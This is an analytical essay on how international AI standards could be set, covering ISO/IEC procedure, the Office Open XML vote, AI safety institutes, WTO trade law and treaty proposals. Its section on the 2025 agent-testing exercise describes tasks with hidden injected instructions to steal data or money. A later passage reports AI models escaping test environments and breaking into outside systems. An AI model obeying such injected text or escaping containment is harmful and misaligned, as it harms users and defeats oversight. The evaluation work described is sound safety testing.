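A Technical Specification is meant for subjects still developing. It can contain requirements, but it skips the enquiry stage, so national bodies that are not P-members of SC 42 will have no vote on 42119-8. A committee can also publish competing specifications, as long as none conflicts with an International Standard. This is quite sensible for an unsettled field, although a developer could then choose whichever specification suited it best.

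A Publicly Available Specification is meant to meet an urgent market need. The committee can write one itself or take over an existing document from an outside organisation, in which case the chair alone can decide to start the ballot. Within six years, the committee must convert the specification into another type of document, or ISO withdraws it. A workshop agreement has the same maximum lifespan, but companies, researchers and others negotiate its text directly, outside the committees, so it carries ISO's name without a vote by countries.

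Only adoption leads directly to a full International Standard. In October 2026 it replaced the fast track, the older procedure for putting a finished outside document to a late-stage vote. A P-member, a category A liaison or the committee's secretariat can propose a document if the organisation that wrote it agrees. A consortium can also apply to become a "Recognized Submitter", which would let it submit documents itself for an initial two years. The application requires an eight-week ballot, which brings the total balloting time to 24 weeks.

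The document has to be nearly perfect when it is submitted. If the enquiry vote succeeds but the comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption process ends. The document can then go through ordinary development only if the submission form allowed for this. The old fast track was more lenient about such changes, and the Office Open XML vote, its best-known use, shows the problems that could result.

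### The Office Open XML vote

Office Open XML is the format of Microsoft's .docx, .xlsx and .pptx files. In 2006 ISO and IEC approved a rival, OpenDocument, as some governments were starting to ask for open formats. Microsoft had already taken its format to Ecma International, an industry association. Ecma approved it in December 2006 and submitted it to JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, for fast-track approval.

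The document was about 6,000 pages long. National bodies had 30 days to point out contradictions with existing standards and then five months to review the text and vote. The ballot closed on 2 September 2007, and the draft failed both tests that ISO still uses.

| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-members in favour | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) | At least two-thirds |
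| All votes against | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | At most one-quarter |

The fast track allowed the text to be changed after a failed ballot. National bodies had submitted 3,522 comments, many of them duplicates, and Ecma prepared 1,027 responses. Delegations met in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008 for a ballot resolution meeting to decide on the changes. In five days they had time to discuss only a minority of the responses, and they settled most of the others in a single written vote.

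Countries then had 30 days to change their votes. Several that had voted against the draft, including the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, switched to voting in favour, and it passed. Countries had to decide before the editors had worked the changes into a complete revised text.

### Packed committees and four appeals

Critics accused Microsoft of packing the committees that decided national votes. The best-documented case is Sweden, where more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee in August 2007 just before its vote and swung it in favour. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, and said this was a mistake it had corrected. The Swedish standards body annulled the result because one participant had voted more than once, not because of the new members, and Sweden abstained.

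Something similar seemed to happen internationally. Around a dozen countries became P-members of JTC 1 shortly before the first ballot closed, and most of them voted in favour. They were entitled to join, and the timing does not prove that anyone recruited them. But the secretariat of SC 34, the subcommittee for document formats, later complained that many of the subcommittee's new members had stopped voting after the ballot, which left unrelated projects short of the turnout they needed.

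In Norway the dispute was about how the standards body reached its decision. It voted in favour in March 2008 although most of its technical committee was opposed, and 13 committee members later resigned. Microsoft's opponents lobbied too. IBM, which supported OpenDocument, campaigned hard against Office Open XML, and Microsoft accused it of trying to block a competitor through the standards process.

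Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. Their complaints differed but centred on the conduct of the Geneva meeting, including the lack of time for discussion and the vote on responses that delegations had not debated. The heads of ISO and IEC advised against taking the appeals further. In August 2008 the two organisations announced that the appeals had not won enough support from their technical management boards, and they published the standard that November.

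### What the hurry achieved

The fast track took 23 months from submission to publication, which is fast for 6,000 pages and quicker than SC 42 was with its benchmarking report. But the procedure mostly postponed disagreement that ordinary drafting would have brought out earlier, and left delegations five days to deal with it. A short, final vote also gave both sides a strong reason to focus their lobbying on a few national committees, some of which were easy to join.

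The outcome has a reasonable defence. The draft failed the first ballot despite the late arrivals, and would have failed even if Sweden's annulled vote had stood. In the second ballot, three P-members would have had to switch from yes to no to defeat it, so Norway's decision alone did not settle the result. National bodies also won real changes to the text, and responsibility for future revisions passed from Microsoft and Ecma to an ISO committee in which countries vote. Since people had already saved huge numbers of documents in Microsoft's formats, a public specification was useful even to those who preferred OpenDocument.

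Those changes took longer to reach users. The revised standard had a "strict" version and a "transitional" one, which kept older features to support existing files. In 2010 Alex Brown, who had chaired the Geneva meeting, criticised Microsoft because the new Office still saved files only in the transitional version. Microsoft added an option to save in the strict version in Office 2013, about five years after the vote.

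ISO's current rules would probably have prevented the second vote. A failed enquiry ballot ends an adoption attempt unless the submitter has agreed to ordinary development and enough members support it. An AI consortium that wanted quick adoption would therefore have to settle most objections, including those of countries with no seat in the consortium, before submitting anything.

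## AI safety institutes as standard setters

Governments could also write a standard outside ISO and submit it later. In 2024 Fort proposed that AI safety institutes write frontier AI standards, working with one another or advising their countries' standards bodies. She argues that the institutes have staff who test advanced models, have the credibility of government bodies and already work together across borders. They can also gather the views of companies and researchers at home. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts standards, research and cooperation among the core functions of the British, American and Japanese institutes. None of the three has regulatory powers, so their standards would be voluntary.

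### Three groups of countries

Fort compares three possible groups. The first consists of the institutes, or similar bodies, of the signatories to the Seoul Declaration, a statement on AI from a May 2024 summit. The signatories are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The second includes the American institute and a Chinese counterpart, with or without the other signatories. The third and widest is SC 42 as it stands, where the institutes would advise their national standards bodies and might supply experts to working groups.

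| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Process and management; measurement and testing | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| US and China | Medium | Medium | High | Process and management | Plans for responding to and recovering from incidents |
| All SC 42 countries | Low | High | Low | Terminology; interfaces | Shared methods for interpretability |

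Fort expects the Seoul signatories to set standards quickly because they are few and fairly like-minded, and she thinks they could revise their documents regularly. The group scores high on expertise because its institutes' research could feed directly into the standards. It scores low on legitimacy because its members are mainly rich countries. China and others might reject the results, and the established standards bodies might resent losing their position. She assigns the setting of safety thresholds to this group because governments with similar values and a similar tolerance for risk should find it easier to agree on a limit.

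The United States and China both have deep technical expertise and many people who know how ISO and the ITU work. Fort thinks they could move faster than ISO because common standards would help both avoid a dangerous race. But China might be reluctant to join a forum made up mostly of American allies. If so, she suggests that the two countries meet alone. The talks would probably be private and exclude industry, civil society and most other countries. She still rates their legitimacy as medium because standards supported by the largest AI powers would probably spread to other countries. Shared plans for handling incidents would suit these talks because they could build trust between the two governments.

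Fort rates SC 42 low on responsiveness because its procedures are slow. She rates it high on legitimacy because governments and industry trust ISO, and because countries such as Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia take part. She rates its expertise as low because national standards bodies are generalists that depend on domestic stakeholders for technical advice, which gives companies a chance to capture the process. She would leave vocabularies and interfaces to SC 42, because these become more useful as more countries adopt them.

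Fort suggests that all three groups could operate at once, so governments would not have to choose one. The institutes would take part in each group, which would keep the groups' standards consistent.

### Problems with the scores

The low score for SC 42's expertise seems to describe the committee without the institutes, even though that option would add them. Fort herself suggests that institutes could supply the missing technical advice and reduce the risk of industry capture. Experts nominated by national standards bodies, not the bodies themselves, write the drafts, and some of those experts know frontier AI well.

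Her legitimacy scores depend heavily on which countries are powerful. A closed agreement between the United States and China would involve fewer governments than the Seoul group, but it scores higher because other countries would probably follow it. They might follow it because they had little choice, which is weaker acceptance than agreeing that the two powers had a right to set the rules.

Fort also gives the most political task, setting safety thresholds, to the group with the lowest legitimacy. This is reasonable if the signatories apply the thresholds only to themselves, as she mostly seems to intend. But harm from a frontier model can cross borders, so a lenient threshold would expose countries that had no say in it.

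One of Fort's examples, interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), is not ready for any group to standardise. She cites a NIST plan that lists it among the subjects needing more basic research first.

### The international network

Governments have come closest to trying the Seoul option. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Kenya was not on Fort's list, and Germany and Italy, which were, are represented only through the EU.

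After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as part of a renewed focus on the science of evaluation, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. This focus is narrower than the role Fort had in mind. The network's joint publications concern how to test a model and leave each government to decide how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

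The network has published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a pilot, in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, in February 2025, which examined how well tests work across languages. The third, from July 2025, covered AI agents and involved all ten members except the United States.

### The 2025 test of AI agents

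*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise in detail. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the half on cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to find out what goes wrong when institutes test agents, so they treated the models' scores as secondary.

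For the half on fraud and leaks, the institutes assembled 156 tasks in English, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them into eight other languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were innocent but vague or risky, such as a request to post a batch of messages, one of which contained a password. The agents worked with simulated tools.

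Two models, a larger closed one and a smaller open one, acted as agents. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and human annotators did the same so that the institutes could compare human and model judgements.

| | Range across languages |
|---|---|
| Larger agent: tasks passed | 33–57% (mean 46%) |
| Smaller agent: tasks passed | 14–35% (mean 23%) |
| Larger judge: disagreement with humans | 15–36% |
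| Smaller judge: disagreement with humans | 23–41% |

The pass rates reflect more than safety, because an agent could fail an innocent task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English went wrong in execution. The institutes also ran each combination of model and language only once, and some translation errors broke the tools. Seah and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact figures.

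Evaluators increasingly use one model to grade another, so the judge models' errors matter for standards. The judge models were usually more lenient than the humans, and in one case treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreement between the judge models and the humans was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A standard that let evaluators rely on an automated judge without human checks could therefore make models look safer than they are, particularly in languages that developers serve poorly.

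The cybersecurity half produced advice on test conditions. Doubling the allowance per attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) led to almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment were a bigger concern. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, and a wrong file name in one task caused four of ten attempts to fail. An evaluator who missed such faults could wrongly conclude that a model lacked a dangerous ability.

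### Expertise without equal participation

The exercise suggests that a few well-staffed institutes would struggle to do this work for everyone else, because part of the expertise is local knowledge. Native speakers had to check the translations, and Canada's Farsi annotators found that agents often completed harmful tasks in English but only partly finished them in Farsi. The annotators attributed this to weaker tool use and expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as the models improved. A team that knew only English might have concluded that the agents were being more cautious in Farsi.

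Members did not share control of the work equally, though. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined the documented role of every member in all three exercises. The leading institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya annotated and analysed Kiswahili answers in the second exercise, and in the third it also wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. Singapore ran the tasks Kenya wrote, within a framework that others had designed.

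The records do not show whether Kenya chose this role. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented model runs either, so national income does not fully explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues also point out that no Indian institute took part, although the exercise tested Telugu and Hindi and the judges were least reliable in those languages and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring, though Adan and colleagues do not claim that more Indian or Kenyan control would have prevented the errors.

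To the network's credit, Kenya's position improved between the second and third exercises. Still, a member that contributes tasks but cannot run them cannot easily check the result or repeat the test when a new model appears. The network's leaders could address this by giving every member direct access to the models and letting each lead at least one part of an exercise, as Adan and colleagues recommend.

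### How fast the network has been

The network produced its three exercises within about nine months of its launch, whereas SC 42's project on testing generative AI was still at an early stage nine months after it began. The network's first joint guidance, on automated tests of language models, also came quickly. Members reached a preliminary consensus in San Diego in December 2025 and published the guidance in July 2026.

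According to NIST (2026), the network's consensus reflected much of the American centre's existing work, including a draft on benchmark evaluations that it had recently released for comment. The network's guidance builds on that draft and repeatedly refers readers to it for detail. A small group can move quickly when one member brings a text that the others broadly accept, but this would also be true to some extent in SC 42.

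Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science give quite specific guidance where they agree. For example, they recommend that evaluators use 70–80% of a test's questions to adjust their prompts and settings, and keep the other 20–30% for the final score. This stops evaluators from tuning their methods to the questions they report on. Members describe the percentages as a rule of thumb and leave open what an evaluator with limited resources should do first.

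The network's members left out tests of agents, even though they had published a large exercise on the subject a year earlier. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as a priority for the next round of guidance. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. No rule obliges members to finish a project, so the network's speed depends on how much they want to do at any given time.

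### Whether anyone uses the results as a standard

The July 2026 guidance is a standard in the broad sense, but it has no certification scheme. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes the guidance as help for evaluators and organisations that assess models, and mentions no law or contract that requires its use.

Software may be spreading the institutes' methods more effectively. The guidance recommends frameworks such as Inspect, from the British institute, and Moonshot, which Singapore used for the joint exercises. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the British institute's tools. Unlike a safety threshold, a tool can spread in the same way as an interface standard, because evaluators who share it can more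 easily repeat and compare one another's tests.

Fort hopes the institutes' standards will spread much as EU rules do, and calls this the "AISI effect". The name comes from the Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide because they want to sell in Europe and would rather not make two versions of a product. The comparison is weakest where the institutes' standards are voluntary, because a developer can ignore them and keep its customers. Fort recognises that the effect would be stronger if the countries involved made the standards binding. Among the network's members, the EU's AI Office is unusual in having regulatory powers of its own.

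China has little reason to defer to standards written by American allies. It has its own draft tests for generative AI, and it can propose projects in SC 42, where it has a vote. Countries without a frontier developer or a large testing institute may welcome a testing method that they can read and use for free, whereas ISO charges for most of its standards. But they have less reason to accept a threshold that reflects how much risk richer countries are willing to take. The network would also need to consider how trade law treats a body that admits members by invitation.

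### Submitting the work to SC 42

Fort partly answers this objection by suggesting that the Seoul group could later submit its standards to SC 42 to make them international standards. No institute has liaison status of its own, so the institutes would need a body such as BSI to propose the standards for adoption.

They would then need support well beyond the network. If only 36 P-members voted, 27 would have to vote in favour, so the network's nine countries would need 18 others even if all their own standards bodies voted in favour. EU countries outside the network might provide some of those votes. Brazil, China, India and other non-members would be voting on a finished text, which they could reject but do little to change.

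Singapore has tried a slower route that gives other countries more influence. Its proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 cites the AI safety institutes' network's February 2025 exercise, which Singapore co-led. SC 42 is drafting the document through its usual process, so experts from other countries can change it. This is probably the clearest case so far of the network's work feeding into a formal standard, but the institutes' earlier work has not exempted the project from ISO's timetable. NIST has its own scheme for preparing drafts before standards bodies take them up.

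When allies draft a standard early, they restore legitimacy best if they are willing to let others rewrite the text. For a testing method, this may only cause delay. Allowing rewrites of a safety threshold could be harder, because the allies might prefer to keep a strict limit among themselves rather than accept a weaker one that SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, would pass.

### Changes at the British and American institutes

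Fort's plan also assumes that institutes will keep their priorities long enough to maintain a standard. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not work on bias or free speech. The institute remains part of a government department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, which could make it awkward to write demanding standards for those companies.

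The American institute has changed more. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, replacing "safety" with "standards". Its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), keeps "standards". That name follows a September 2026 order telling federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

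The centre's priorities have also become more openly national. A March 2026 NIST presentation lists its areas of focus, which include tracking competition with China and shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. In February, NIST said the centre would advocate for US interests in the network. Other members presumably pursue their own interests too, but the centre's shift weakens Fort's assumption that the Seoul group is like-minded enough to agree quickly on thresholds.

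The centre has also lacked stable leadership. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the government hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry this could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings. Others think closeness to the president could bring it more influence and money.

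The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law, rename it again and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it.

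ABC News also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on AI safety had stopped. The centre has continued to write guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft about uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people carry out a task. NIST has also announced key practices for responding to incidents during AI training and testing. Fort thought incident response was the subject best suited to joint work with China.

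Evaluators can check a method themselves even if they distrust the centre that wrote it. The centre's independence matters much more to them if they must also rely on its unpublished test results.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Better access to SC 42 would not make a reluctant country apply a standard. As a remedy, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states create an International AI Organisation to certify whether each country's regulation meets international standards. National authorities would license and inspect companies. The proposal borrows from civil aviation, where an international organisation audits how well states oversee their airlines.

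Certified countries could refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries. A country that wanted access to those markets would have a reason to enforce the standards, even if its developers would gain from ignoring them. Fort's network has no comparable means of pressure.

Trade restrictions would make legitimacy more important, however. A country can ignore voluntary guidance that it considers unfair, but losing access to chips or export markets could seriously harm it. The organisation might improve compliance, but creating it would take difficult negotiations. Its members would still have to agree on detailed standards before they could certify anyone, so drafting might not be any faster.

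*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals of this kind and puts forward a treaty that combines a network of safety institutes with binding international oversight. The treaty would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and their developers would face audits of their models, information security and governance. The international network would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

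Their review shows little agreement on the threshold, even among people who want such a treaty. Proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic calculations used to train a model), a 10,000-fold difference. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴. Some of this disagreement is technical, since computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But the choice also depends on how much risk and interference with research people will accept, which greater expertise would not settle.

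The limits would also need frequent revision, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. One treaty proposal in the review has its parties meet at least once a year, while other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. A network of institutes could perhaps keep to the faster schedule if the treaty let it change the limits without every government's ratification, but governments would have to give it far more authority than the present network has.

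The institutes are even further from having the proposed power to pause development. The British institute depends on companies' consent, and Scholefield and colleagues quote its view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. An institute could still call for a pause if it found evidence of danger, but finding none would not prove that development was safe to continue.

In October 2026, after AI models had escaped their test environments and broken into outside organisations' systems, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They called for an international body to standardise good practice in aligning and containing AI models and to record containment failures. The signatories want governments and a wide range of experts to help establish it, but do not specify which countries would belong or how they would vote.

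## The WTO tuna ruling on bodies that admit members by invitation

A standards body's membership rules also matter in trade law. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) limits how far governments can obstruct imports with product requirements, and it gives international standards a status that other documents lack. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, held that a standard does not qualify as international if new countries can join the body behind it only by invitation from existing members. The same reasoning would apply to an invitation-only network of AI safety institutes.

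### What an international standard gains

Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement requires governments to base technical regulations (mandatory rules about products) on relevant international standards, including those close to completion, unless the standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a government's legitimate aims. An international standard can therefore constrain countries that voted against it or never took part. In *EC – Sardines* (2002), Peru used Article 2.4 to defeat a European rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, because an international food standard let sellers use the name, with a qualifier, for other species.

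Under Article 2.5, WTO tribunals presume that a regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues an aim that the agreement lists, such as safety, and follows a relevant international standard. A complaining country can still try to prove otherwise.

Suppose a country requires developers to test AI models for dangerous abilities before selling them. If it takes its test method from an international standard, it starts any dispute with this presumption in its favour. If no relevant international standard exists, Article 2.4 doesn't forbid it from using a closed body's method. The closed body's standard is still lawful, but the country loses the presumption, and other governments have no duty to use the same method.

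Annex 1.4 of the TBT Agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is "open to the relevant bodies of at least all Members" of the WTO. The agreement has no list of approved organisations, although Roberts and Ziosi describe ISO, IEC and ITU as formally recognised by the WTO. The Appellate Body noted the lack of a list in its tuna report, *United States* (2012), and contrasted the agreement with the WTO's food safety agreement, which names specific bodies. It inferred that the TBT Agreement is also meant to encourage standards from newcomers. ISO therefore has to meet the same test as a new AI body.

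### The six principles

In 2000 the TBT Committee, on which every WTO member sits, agreed by consensus on six principles for writing international standards. A compilation by the WTO (2017) gives the full text.

| Principle | What it asks of a standards body |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Announce new projects early, share drafts on request and allow time for written comments |
| Openness | Admit relevant bodies of all WTO members without discrimination, at every stage from proposal to vote |
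| Impartiality and consensus | Try to reconcile all views and favour no supplier, country or region |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Respond to regulation, markets and new technology, and identify obsolete standards |
| Coherence | Avoid duplicating the work of other international standards bodies |
| Development dimension | Find tangible ways to help developing countries take part |

The decision says that bodies "should" observe these principles, and an earlier WTO panel had treated it as only a statement of preference. The Appellate Body, however, held that the decision can count as a later agreement among WTO members about what the treaty means, to the extent that it bears specifically on the term in dispute.

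A small expert body might do better than ISO on effectiveness, which includes keeping up with technology. That probably would not make up for closed membership, because openness is also part of the treaty's own definition. The coherence principle is a further problem for any outside body that writes a testing standard while SC 42 is working on the same subject.

### The dispute over dolphin-safe tuna

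In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath schools of dolphins, so some fleets chase the dolphins and encircle them with a net to catch the tuna. American law denied a "dolphin-safe" label to tuna caught this way, even if no dolphin died. Companies could still sell the tuna without the label.

Mexico wanted the United States to use the definition in the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), which Crowley and Howse describe in *Tuna–Dolphin II* as a regional intergovernmental regime. That definition allowed fleets to encircle dolphins as long as none died or was seriously injured in that catch. Mexico argued that the definition was a relevant international standard and that Article 2.4 obliged the United States to base its label on it.

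The panel, which hears a dispute first, agreed that the AIDCP definition was a relevant international standard. It considered the AIDCP open because its parties could invite any state to join. Mexico still lost the claim because it had not shown that the definition would achieve the United States' aims at its chosen level of protection. The United States nevertheless appealed the finding that the AIDCP was an international standards body.

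The Appellate Body set out three requirements for such a body:

1. It must be a legal or administrative entity with specific tasks and composition. It need not be a formal organisation.
2. It must have recognised activities in standardisation. A single standard can be enough, but recognition by the countries that wrote it may not be.
3. Its membership must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. This must hold at every stage of a standard's development, and the entry rules must not put some members at a disadvantage in law or in practice.

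Mexico said an invitation to join the AIDCP was a formality and that no other country had expressed interest. The Appellate Body accepted that an invitation could be a formality, but only if it followed automatically once a WTO member asked to join. The AIDCP's parties decided on invitations by consensus, so Mexico had not shown that the process was automatic. The AIDCP therefore failed the third requirement. The Appellate Body did not need to decide whether the AIDCP met the other two, and it left open whether an international standard must be based on consensus.

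A law firm's note on Mondaq (2012) reports that Mexico still won its separate claim that the label rules were discriminatory. Article 2.5's presumption concerns only unnecessary obstacles to trade, so a country that followed an international standard exactly could still lose if it treated foreign products worse than its own.

*Tuna* (2012), a post on a trade-law blog, objects that the WTO itself would fail this test, because its members also decide whom to admit. The post notes that the ruling demands more of voluntary standards than international law demands of treaties. But a treaty binds only the states that accept it, whereas Article 2.4 can oblige a WTO member to use a standard it had no part in writing. The Appellate Body relied on this effect when it stressed representative participation.

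### Applying the test to AI bodies

The three requirements are, for practical purposes, a settled interpretation of the agreement, because later panels usually follow the Appellate Body. No panel has applied them to an AI standards body, so the results in this table are inferences.

| Requirement | Closed network of AI safety institutes | Company-run authority | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entity with specific tasks and composition | Probably met | Met | Met |
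| Recognised activities in standardisation | Arguable | Doubtful at first | Met |
| Open to all WTO members | Not met | Not met if the founders choose members | Met for nearly all |
| Favours no particular interests | Arguable | Not met if the founders keep special rights | Met in its formal rules |

The network of AI safety institutes could probably meet the first requirement, since it has a defined membership, a coordinator and a shared task. Its July 2026 guidance on automated evaluations could count as standardisation activity even though it is the first such document. But only ten of the WTO's more than 160 members belong to the network, and recognition is easier to show when more countries take part. If the existing members decide whom to admit, the network fails the third requirement for the same reason as the AIDCP.

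Some of the network's members would find it awkward to argue that a body countries can join only by invitation is open. In the tuna case, the United States said that such a body is not open, and the EU and Japan also doubted that the AIDCP was open enough.

To qualify, the network would need a rule to admit a relevant body from any WTO member on request. New members would need the right to propose subjects, comment on drafts and take part in decisions. Requiring each country to have a well-staffed testing institute first could shut out poorer countries in practice, so the network should let a ministry or national standards body join instead. It could probably keep sensitive model tests in a separate, closed group, because the openness requirement concerns the development of standards. Open admission would allow China to join the standards work, which some current members might not accept.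 Fort's proposal for like-minded countries' institutes to write standards together has the same problem.

The openness requirement covers every stage of a document's development, so the network could not meet it by opening its membership after the document was finished. The members would have to develop the document again, or at least reopen it for substantial revision.

A company-run authority, such as the one that three AI companies are planning, could argue that its procedures matter more than who founded it. Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards organisation ASTM, argues more generally that the 2000 decision makes the process, not the body's name, the critical element. The Appellate Body's ruling gives this some support because it allows for new bodies. But the Appellate Body also held that a standard is international mainly because of the characteristics of the body that approves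 it, so public consultation would not make up for closed membership.

It is less clear whether an authority would qualify if it admitted companies from every country but no public bodies. The treaty does not define "relevant bodies", but the Appellate Body refers to WTO members and their national standards bodies when it discusses participation, which suggests that admitting only companies would be risky. It would be safest to let each WTO member's standards body or AI safety agency join on request, with the same rights as the founders and at a fee that poorer countries could afford. The authority would also need to publish drafts, answer comments and have a procedure for reaching consensus.

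The founders could then no longer control the standards through reserved seats or vetoes, which might remove much of their reason for creating their own authority. They would still benefit from paid staff and a narrower subject than ISO's.

ISO fits the test much better. JTC 1 is the parent committee for ISO's AI work, and its *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* presents the drafting rules as a safeguard for the six principles. Almost any country can join ISO, and any national body can become a P-member of SC 42. This openness should also help ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI, qualify, even though only P-members will vote on it.

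Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a separate customs territory, but its standards body cannot join ISO. On a literal reading of the TBT Agreement, ISO is therefore not open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. This is an inference, and a panel would probably be reluctant to act on it, because the agreement borrows many of its definitions from a joint ISO and IEC guide. ISO could remove the doubt by accepting standards bodies from any WTO member, but China would presumably object.

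A document written outside ISO probably becomes an international standard if ISO adopts it, because ISO's members can comment and vote first, but this too is unsettled. The 2000 decision applies its principles to technical work that an international body delegates under contract, but does not mention finished texts from elsewhere. A challenger could argue that a closed group had made all the important choices earlier, when most countries had no access.

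### How much the advantage is worth

The TBT Agreement covers goods and expressly excludes standards for services. It fairly clearly applies to a robot or a medical device that contains AI, but it is much less clear whether it applies to a frontier model that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy. 고 (2026) writes in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that AI has features of both goods and services and keeps changing, while the agreement's drafters had static, tangible goods in mind. *Navigating the AI Frontier* also lists whether AI fits the agreement as an open question.

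Governments often act as if at least some AI rules fall under the TBT Agreement. Locks (2023) notes that the EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee in 2021, and that members increasingly notify rules on software and AI. Notification may only be a precaution, so it does not settle whether the agreement covers these rules.

A closed body would gain little if a tribunal classed a model as a service. Under the WTO's services agreement, tribunals also take account of international standards when they assess certain domestic rules, though the agreement's wording is weaker than Article 2.4's. Again, only standards from bodies open to all WTO members count.

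Even for goods, Article 2.4 leaves governments some flexibility over which standard they choose and how they use it, as Wijkström and McDaniels (2013) point out in *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*. According to Roberts and Ziosi, the exceptions are broad enough for national rules to diverge in practice. In the tuna case, for example, the panel found that the United States could keep its own definition because Mexico had not proved that the alternative definition would meet the United States' aims. A government that wanted stricter tests of frontier models than ISO recommended could likewise argue that the ISO standard would not meet its aims. That argument would be strong if the standard covered only text prompts and not agents.

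Article 2.4 does not bind private buyers either. A bank can demand compliance with a company consortium's standard, and an insurer can charge more without it, regardless of whether the consortium's membership rules would satisfy the WTO. The agreement also excludes the specifications that governments write for their own purchases. If pressure from customers and public purchasers were enough to make frontier developers comply, a closed body would not need international status.

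Enforcement has weakened too. According to the Third World Network, the Appellate Body has not functioned since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that on 24 November a proposal from 132 members to fill the vacancies failed for the 102nd time. The United States says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that were not in the WTO agreements.

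A country that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a tribunal with no judges. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, reports that the United States did this in February after losing a case about tax credits. Some members, including the EU and China, have agreed to an interim system for arbitrating appeals between them. A dispute over AI rules between the EU and China could still reach a binding result, but one involving the United States might not.

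The definition of an international standard still matters outside litigation. WTO members use the TBT Committee to question each other's draft regulations. A government that based its AI rules on a closed body's standard could expect countries outside that body to ask why they should accept it, and the government could not reply that they had been free to join.

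## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the general-purpose AI code of practice. Independent experts, rather than a standards body, drafted the code for the European Commission in 2024 and 2025. Under the Act, the code is a stopgap until formal European standards exist, but the Commission has not yet asked anyone to write those standards for general-purpose models.

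### Two routes to compliance

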